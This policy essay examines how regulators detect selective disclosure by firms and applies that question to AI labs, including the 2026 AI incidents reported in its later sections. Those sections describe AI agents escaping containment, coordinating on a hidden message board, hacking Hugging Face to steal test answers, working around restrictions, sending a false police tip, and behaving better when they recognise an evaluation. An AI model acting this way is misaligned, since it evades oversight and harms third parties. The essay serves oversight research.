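Losing permission to operate can hurt a company far more than a fine. The Drive's *GM's Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back* contrasts Cruise's small payment to the utilities commission with its absence from California's roads since October 2023. It attributes the suspension to Cruise's failure to cooperate, though the DMV had also decided the cars were unsafe.

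A suspension takes effect immediately, and its cost grows with the size of the business, so a legislature doesn't have to guess the right size of the penalty in advance. It also gives the company a reason to correct the record quickly. Volkswagen debated test results with regulators for more than a year, but admitted the defeat device within weeks of their threat to withhold certificates for its 2016 diesels.

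The threat of suspension works only if regulators can check the firm's answer, which they could not do with Audi. Suspensions also hurt customers and employees who did nothing wrong, and an agency may be politically unable to suspend a product that millions of people use every day.

### Assuming the worst about missing evidence

A court that draws an adverse inference assumes that evidence a company destroyed or withheld would have hurt its case. This reduces what the company gains by hiding evidence, even if nobody recovers it.

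Jurors deter companies from deleting messages only if they assume the messages were damaging enough. Suppose that companies' deleted messages would have added between zero and $100 million to the damages they owed, with every amount equally likely. If jurors assume the average, $50 million, a company whose messages would have added $80 million saves $30 million by deleting them. Companies whose messages would have added less than $50 million do better to keep them. Jurors who realise this should assume that deleted messages would have added more than $50 million, and raise their estimate to the average of that range, $75 million. If they continue this reasoning, they reach $100 million, and no company gains by deleting messages.

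Real jurors would probably be less suspicious of a firm's silence than they should be. In the laboratory experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, people trusted silent senders too much until they got repeated feedback, which jurors don't get because they decide only one case. An explicit instruction from the judge might help, though the experiment did not test this.

US federal courts also limit adverse inferences. A judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only after finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of them. This protects companies that lose files by accident, but intent is usually the hardest thing to prove about missing evidence.

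An agency has more freedom when a company needs its approval, because it can treat missing evidence as a reason to refuse. Ranbaxy lost an application for an antibiotic because it would not hand over its audits, and the FDA didn't have to establish what was in them.

### Making someone sign

The company pays the fines, but an individual decides what goes into the report. Personal certification reduces this mismatch by making a named executive vouch for the report. US law has required it for listed companies' financial reports since 2002, and an executive who knowingly certifies a false one can go to prison.

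Certification also makes it harder to divide responsibility among so many people that no one is accountable. A Cruise executive who had to swear that the post-crash details were complete would have had a strong reason to ask what happened after the crash.

A cautious executive might respond by avoiding bad news, so the standard for liability matters. US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and deliberate ignorance is no defence if a certificate is false. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, quotes the law, which forbids issuing a certificate if someone using reasonable care would have "reason to know the certificate is false or misleading".

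The Cybercab is a Tesla with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit on 3 September 2026, the day commercial service began in Austin, and said in *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) that it would examine how far Tesla had relied on its own decision that some standards did not apply. A week later, the agency escalated to a Special Order with 21 requests. Lambert explains that an audit query is only a request, but Tesla had to answer the order under oath and faced a penalty of up to $139 million.

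A sworn answer exposes a firm to much heavier penalties for a later contradiction, but only if someone finds the contradiction. Certification did not stop Volkswagen, apparently because its managers expected nobody to discover the software. The general effect of certification is hard to measure because a new rule usually covers every company at once, leaving no comparison group.

### Credit for owning up

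Daily fines give a company a reason to correct an omission quickly, but they can also discourage it from correcting an old one. If a company realises it should have filed a crash report 100 days ago and files now, NHTSA could fine it up to about $2.8 million. If it stays silent and NHTSA has a 5% chance of finding the crash after 1,000 days, the expected penalty is 5% of $27.9 million, or about $1.4 million. Silence is cheaper unless NHTSA cuts the fine for coming forward by more than half.

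If regulators are too lenient, a company can hide a fault, wait to see whether anyone notices, and still get credit for confessing when a reporter calls. That credit should therefore be largest before the agency has asked any questions and shrink quickly after that.

Authorities often give credit for cooperation that comes after they have opened an investigation. Prosecutors rewarded Cruise partly for sharing some privileged documents and making witnesses available. But according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, Cruise offered to cooperate after learning that the government had opened its own investigation. The European Commission lowered Facebook's fine because the company admitted the infringement and gave up its rights to see the file and have a hearing, but Facebook did this after the Commission had set out its case. These concessions saved investigators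 time but did not reveal an omission that the authorities would otherwise have missed.

AveXis came closer to genuine self-reporting, since it told the FDA about the altered data before inspectors arrived. But it waited until five weeks after approval, when the disclosure could no longer delay the launch. A better rule would have given AveXis credit only if it had told the FDA in March instead of June.

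### The Gujarat auditor experiment

The best evidence on incentives for honest reporting comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised experiment conducted with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. The experiment tested whether auditors would report pollution honestly if the factories no longer chose and paid them.

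Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat had been required to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollution in the air and wastewater, and sent the results to the regulator. The system had strong safeguards on paper, including required qualifications for auditors and a three-year limit on working for the same plant. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit that cost up to about $800 to do properly, so some auditors were probably inventing readings instead of taking them. The regulator did not trust the reports, so it barely looked at them.

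The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A control group of 240 kept the old system, and the other 233 got a package of four changes.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges rechecked a random 20% of readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
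- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned about $700 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the most accurate half $1,050.

To measure honesty under the old system, the researchers also had engineers secretly recheck a sample of the control plants. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

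The reforms reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement can't be explained by honest firms joining the new scheme and dishonest ones avoiding it.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants in the reformed group also polluted less, with emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than those of control plants. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average depends partly on a few extremely dirty control plants. When the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction was 0.11 standard deviations.

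### Why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up

Because audits were more honest, every plant in the reformed group was more likely to be caught, but only the worst polluters cut their emissions much. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, a rise that could have been due to chance.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities in under 10% of cases. When emissions were more than ten times the limit, it did so over 70% of the time. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an accurate report, so it had little reason to spend money on cleaner equipment. This fits the deterrence formula, which predicts that better detection does little to change behaviour unless a serious penalty follows.

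The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as they could earn a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

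The researchers tentatively estimated that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300.

How well the results apply to other industries depends mostly on whether someone can repeat the auditor's work. A second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet ten days later. Nobody can repeat a crash, and repeating a drug trial would take years, so rechecking either would mean relying on original records. Complicated businesses also take longer to understand than a textile factory, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to them for more than a year at a time.

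The underlying conflict of interest is common, though. Companies under audit hired their own auditors in every market the researchers knew of. The researchers also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers doing the rechecks might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Plants also knew when their auditor was coming, so they could run their pollution controls properly just for that day.

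The reform mainly improved the reports that plants submitted, but many plants submitted none. Each year, 30% of the plants in the reformed group filed no audit, about the same share as in the control group. Some were exempt or had closed, but the researchers found signs that especially dirty plants in the control group were choosing not to file. The regulator could legally close a plant for failing to file, but it evidently did not do so often enough to make every plant comply.

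## What can outsiders see inside AI labs today?

No American agency has a power over AI models equivalent to that of Gujarat's regulator, which could send engineers to a factory to repeat a measurement. As of December 2026, European Union officials can legally demand a lab's documents and test its models, while American officials mostly read what the labs have to publish or choose to show them. A few private evaluators now work inside two of the labs and see much more, but the labs control part of what the evaluators can tell the public.

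### What the laws require

Three laws matter most: the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
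| Can officials demand documents? | Yes | Through general subpoena powers | Through general subpoena powers |
| Can officials test models? | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Only the EU law explicitly punishes an incomplete answer. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in response to a formal request, even if the developer was only negligent. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, compared with the 1% that Facebook risked in its merger case.

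The Commission's AI Office can also check the answer. If a company's documents are not enough, the office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can ask for access to the source code. Refusing access carries the same maximum fine.

The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations does. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, and it must also evaluate the model and report serious incidents. Labs that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also accept fixed deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. They also send the AI Office a safety report on each model when they put it on the market. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

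These duties depend on a model reaching the EU market. A lab may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it, and the Commission's authority over such a model is much less clear.

SB 53 covers internal use more directly. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and release a report with each new model summarising their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The developer writes this summary itself, and the public can't obtain it through a records request.

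Developers may redact what they publish under SB 53 to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years, so an investigator can ask for it.

SB 53 requires labs to report only a narrow set of incidents. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model stealing another company's data may not qualify. The 15-day reporting period starts only when the lab discovers the incident, so a lab that rarely checks its logs will have less to report.

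SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. An omission therefore breaks that rule only if it makes something else the company said misleading. A $1 million fine is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to these duties. With a 50% chance of detection, it would deter only omissions worth less than $500,000 to the company.

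Before the RAISE Act took effect, New York lawmakers amended it to be close to SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. It differs mainly in its shorter deadline, its higher fine for repeat violations and its new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

Staff who report concerns have uneven protection:

- In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, but probably does little for someone working in San Francisco.
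- SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.
- The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section of its own. New York's general labor law protects employees, former employees and many contractors who report illegal or dangerous practices.

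Hyundai engineer Kim Gwang-ho worked on a team that handled recalls, so a law like SB 53 might have covered him. It would be less likely to cover a programmer on another team who read the same report.

### Government testing by permission

The US government tests models before release, but only with the labs' consent. The Next Web reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI have joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models. The center has fewer than 200 staff and had completed more than 40 evaluations when the three companies joined. Labs often send it versions with weakened safeguards so testers can check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack.

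The center gets valuable evidence that a public user could not. But it has no subpoena power and can't block a release, and a lab can withdraw from the program at any time. A lab that discovered a dangerous ability could legally keep the model out of the program and release it anyway.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to create a framework for these reviews, and in August the leading companies agreed to one at the White House. The government did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, pieced together its main terms from press reports and people familiar with the process. Developers can voluntarily submit a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but one source said it defined neither term clearly. It appears to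 leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit, objected that a rulebook known only to tech companies can't protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Smaller labs fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" models from larger rivals.

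Officials have good reason to keep some of this secret, because a lab that knows the exact test can train its model to pass, much as Volkswagen designed its software around a published driving schedule. But they could keep only the details of the tests secret, as CARB did with its screening for defeat devices. They could still publish which models the framework covers, which versions a lab should submit and what happens if a test goes badly. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a lab has left out a model it should have submitted.

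The timing of outside tests is also a problem. Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible instead of early versions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the year's most serious incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has an interest in deeper access, but its point about timing is correct.

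### The incidents behind the bills in Congress

In that incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July, a group of its models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. One of the models was still unreleased. OpenAI's researchers later traced the incident to early May, when autonomous agents struggling with their security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository.

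Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had hacked three other companies months earlier without anyone noticing. The models did this from a test environment that a contractor had mistakenly put online.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about these break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is slightly overstated for OpenAI, since Hugging Face's security team had also noticed suspicious activity and could have gone public. It is accurate for the Anthropic cases, because although the three victims may have had traces of the intrusions in their systems, apparently none recognised what had happened.

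Their preferred remedy is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would create licensed "independent verification organizations", private bodies of technical experts who would check whether a lab's safety framework actually keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. Freedman and Hadfield expect this to build up expertise outside the labs and give insurers a basis for pricing AI risks. Trahan also wants a civilian agency in charge, so that people can see and question its decisions. (Freedman runs Fathom, a group that has promoted this kind of verification, so he is not a neutral judge of the bill.)

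A license is useful only if the agency issuing it can tell a good verifier from a lenient one. Gujarat's rules on auditors' qualifications did not keep the auditors honest. A verifier that measures a lab against the lab's own framework could also approve a lab that fully follows a weak one.

Anthropic circulated a different bill, which Politico published in October. It would not require evaluators to have a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

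Requiring a court's approval would protect labs from the arbitrary decisions Thierer fears. But the government would need evidence of an imminent risk, and the lab would hold most of that evidence. A single national standard would be simpler for labs to follow than separate state laws, but in setting one, Congress could remove duties such as SB 53's reports on internal use without replacing them.

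In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including mandatory outside testing, evaluators inside labs and a government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. That is a reason to read the details carefully, though the rules could suit Anthropic and still be good.

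Congress could see more inside AI labs without passing a new law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic's internal evidence on how quickly AI is improving. A subpoena would get documents once, without the chance an evaluator has to keep asking questions.

### Evaluators who work inside the labs

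An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a lab with some or all of an employee's access. In September, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both promised such access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given this access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The company compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. This comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

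OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show that the terms differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
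| Scale | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | In its first assessment, how far AI speeds up research | Whether models secretly work against their developer | How well OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception |
| Access | Internal data and interviews, with some requests open to refusal | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts |
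| Limits on publication | No veto, but Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm what its employees said | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

METR's work at OpenAI will begin with the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. METR will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

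In each case the lab picked the evaluator. OpenAI must also approve individual Transluce staff members, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest concerns. Those are sensible grounds for rejecting someone, but the company could also use them to exclude a difficult critic.

None of the OpenAI arrangements matches what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees properly. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can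 ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The missing Slack access is a serious limitation, because in the Cruise case Slack messages helped establish what staff knew and when. Employees are also unlikely to share concerns about their employer if the employer has to join the conversation.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. This protects OpenAI from published gossip, but gives the company some control over what Apollo can publish from its best source of leads. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limited Apollo's conclusions.

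The evaluators' right to describe what they could not see or publish is the best feature of these agreements. Transluce will list every request for more access and whether OpenAI approved it. If an evaluator can write "we saw important evidence and the company removed it", this takes away the doubt that protects silent firms in Dye's model, much as a privilege log does.

The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is more worrying, because an unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings, but the terms Transluce describes don't entitle any government agency to them.

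OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Before announcing the program, it set out principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before the public hears about them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is easier to justify for a report of an exploitable security hole than for a finding that the company's safety tests are poor.

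In October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that a three-week embedded exercise at OpenAI had found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

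### METR's findings on Anthropic

In the most revealing assessment so far, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on training, staffing and the performance of unreleased models, but did not request or receive access to try those models themselves.

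In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applied to well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and gradable results. METR would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

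Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. The company meets the threshold if it either observes this rate or expects it.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in that version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's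 main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording matched Anthropic's best guess but omitted its doubts, which mattered because the estimate was close to the threshold. A company can leave out uncertainty like this without meaning to mislead anyone, and only a reader with both versions could have noticed the difference.

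In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the review and did not see the unredacted report, judged that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

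Anthropic had said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's report may have prompted the change, but so may the company's own forecasts or its lawyers. Companies that sell shares to the public are liable for misleading statements in these filings, so they have a strong reason to be careful.

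METR had disagreed with Anthropic on this subject before. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists the redacted material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

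Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, but said the missing details had commercial value and might help rival labs speed up. This is a stronger argument for secrecy than most companies have. If rapid progress is itself dangerous, publishing instructions for it would harm the public as well as Anthropic. METR was also free to publish its main conclusions, including the critical ones, so the redacted evidence can't have been entirely embarrassing to the company.

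Readers still can't check those conclusions from the published data. METR's main benchmark analysis gave an acceleration of 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR's judgement that the true figure was about two therefore relies partly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

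A drug company can also keep trade secrets out of the public record, but the FDA still sees them and can refuse approval. In this case, the outsider with the fullest view was METR, a nonprofit with no legal powers, working at Anthropic's invitation. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It took no payment from Anthropic, but one member of its team discussed a role with the company and received an offer, which they declined. A colleague without this conflict reviewed their work.

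Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between improving its models' capabilities and making them safe. METR had not yet reached any conclusion. The public knows about the dropped check only because METR was able to disclose it.

METR had worse terms when it reviewed an earlier part of the same risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, yet the review revealed far less than the later, heavily redacted assessment. The share of a report that is redacted is therefore a poor measure of how open the company has been.

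### The false tip in the spam folder

METR had deep access, but only for the questions it had agreed to study. Other outsiders can hold evidence about a lab by accident. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, submitted a false tip about a killing to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The police received the message, but it was marked as spam, so they did not know that an AI model had sent them false information.

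Detecting and reporting the problem took about two months, a delay the Philadelphia police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the wider pattern on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

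Marking the message as spam was reasonable, since police receive plenty of nonsense, and it probably kept detectives from wasting time on the tip. But it also meant nobody had a reason to ask where the message came from. The school district in Austin could pick out Waymo's cars in its footage because they are easy to recognise, whereas a web form filled in by an AI model can look like one filled in by a person.

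Neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules on serious incidents would clearly have required Anthropic to report the tip, because nobody was hurt and no major system failed. The police could not have matched the tip to an official report even if they had looked for one.

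## Which detection methods would work on AI labs?

The Philadelphia police had a record of an AI incident in their spam folder, but they had no way to recognise it. Practical details like this determine whether a detection method from another industry would work on AI labs. Four questions cover most of them:

- Does a record of the event exist outside the firm?
- Can outsiders test the product itself?
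- Is there a complete list of tests or incidents to compare with the firm's report?
- Can the regulator understand what it gets?

A method can work without a yes to all four questions. Road tests exposed Volkswagen even though no outsider had a list of its software functions, because anyone could rent a Jetta and test it. But a single no can make a method fail. NHTSA, for example, had Cruise's full video on the first day but didn't immediately notice the dragging.

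### Who else has a record?

Cross-checking means comparing a firm's report with records the firm doesn't control. The best test of this method on an AI lab so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reconstructed it from a log of more than 17,000 events. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had already told the police but didn't know whose AI was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), an internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were the attackers, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

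The victim's record was about as good as a regulator could hope for, but it didn't identify the lab. If OpenAI had stayed silent, investigators would have had to trace the attack through the public services it used, which might not have worked.

Outside records are still useful after a lab has come forward. By late July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report and OpenAI had published seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). A regulator could have asked OpenAI about each fact in Hugging Face's report that was missing from the bullets. OpenAI's 37-page report in August was much fuller, but it left out the specific instructions its researchers had given the agents.

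Outsiders can sometimes find undisclosed incidents by searching public records. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* describes how two outside researchers found 15,000 edits on a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. OpenAI had known about the May incident but had not disclosed it.

Cloud providers and customers hold other evidence. A cloud provider can see how much computing power a lab rents and when, though some providers are also major investors in the labs they serve. Customers can keep records of their own conversations, but only with models the lab has released.

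Internal training and testing leave far fewer traces, because labs try to run them in environments cut off from outside systems. Cross-checking therefore works best when containment has already failed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's models used a secret message board throughout May and June before finding a way onto the internet. Staff noticed the escape and cleaned up the affected system, but the models broke out again two days later. OpenAI shut them down only after they had hacked another company. No outsider could have reported the message board while the models were still confined to OpenAI's systems.

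Regulators could make outside records easier to use by requiring labs to send their test agents' internet traffic through registered addresses. A website owner or police force that received something odd could then look up the address to identify the lab. This would be cheap and might have identified the false tip in Philadelphia, but it would miss a model that escaped by an unregistered route.

### Testing a model that may recognise the test

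Outsiders can test a released model by asking it questions, without the lab's help, much as West Virginia University's researchers could test a rented car. This lets them check many public claims, such as that the model refuses to help with cyberattacks.

But the model may be able to tell a test from real use and behave better during the test. Apollo Research (2026) calls this evaluation awareness. It warns that a deceptive model with this ability could appear harmless in testing and act differently after release.

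Evaluation awareness has much the same effect as Volkswagen's defeat device, which also produced genuine test readings that didn't represent normal use. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the defeat device deliberately and discussed it in emails, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, and the lab may not know. Reporting the flattering results is a mistake if the lab does so in good faith, but it is selective disclosure if the lab has seen signs that its model recognised the test and leaves them out of its report.

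CARB exposed Volkswagen partly by running the car for longer than the official test. Evaluators can similarly make their tests longer and more like ordinary work. But Volkswagen's software relied on a few sensor readings, while a model could react to almost any detail in the text it receives. A model's answers also vary between attempts, so evaluators need many attempts to distinguish a real change in behaviour from chance.

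Auditors could also look inside the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a developer that sometimes gave auditors its model's real answer to a query and sometimes substituted the answer to a different query. They trained small neural networks to spot the substitutions in 1,500 simple models, and varied the number of queries, the size of the auditing network and how much of the model's internal calculations it could access. Access to the internal calculations was decisive, and access to the earliest ones helped most.

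Deeper access helped more with some tasks than others. When auditors measured whether a model treated two groups differently, extra queries and computing power helped more than access to its internals. Goyal and colleagues also tested lie detection on four large language models. A little internal access gave most of the benefit, and more access did not always help the detector catch kinds of lies it had not seen in training. The substitution result is the most relevant to selective disclosure, but it comes from models far simpler than a lab's best ones.

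Evaluators also need to know which model they are testing. An internal research prototype led the attack on Hugging Face, and it ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its public products. The outside researchers who investigated the attack could not query the prototype, and they would have learned little about it from testing ChatGPT.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) found that companies rarely test models both with and without safeguards. Reporting only one kind of test can mislead, because tests with safeguards show what ordinary users can get from the model, while tests without them show what a thief could do with it or what the model might do inside the lab. A regulator should therefore ask for a list of every version and choose which ones to test.

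### Registering tests in advance

In medicine, registering trials before anyone knows the results lets regulators notice when some go unreported. AI labs have no comparable system. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes advance registration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. It also found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent safety finding.

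Labs make many other choices. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists the model, the wording of instructions and the settings that control how random the answers are. A lab could try several wordings and report only the one that gave the safest answers, or stop testing as soon as the results looked good.

To prevent this, a lab could register the harms it will test for, how it will choose test cases, what result would change its decision and how rare a failure the test can detect, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts. The chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

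1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is about 10% for 100 attempts and 95% for 3,000. A lab that reports "no dangerous behaviour" after 100 attempts may be telling the truth about a model that would behave dangerously thousands of times a day in public use. If the lab has to register the number of attempts and the failure rate it wants to rule out, a regulator can see in advance that the test is too small.

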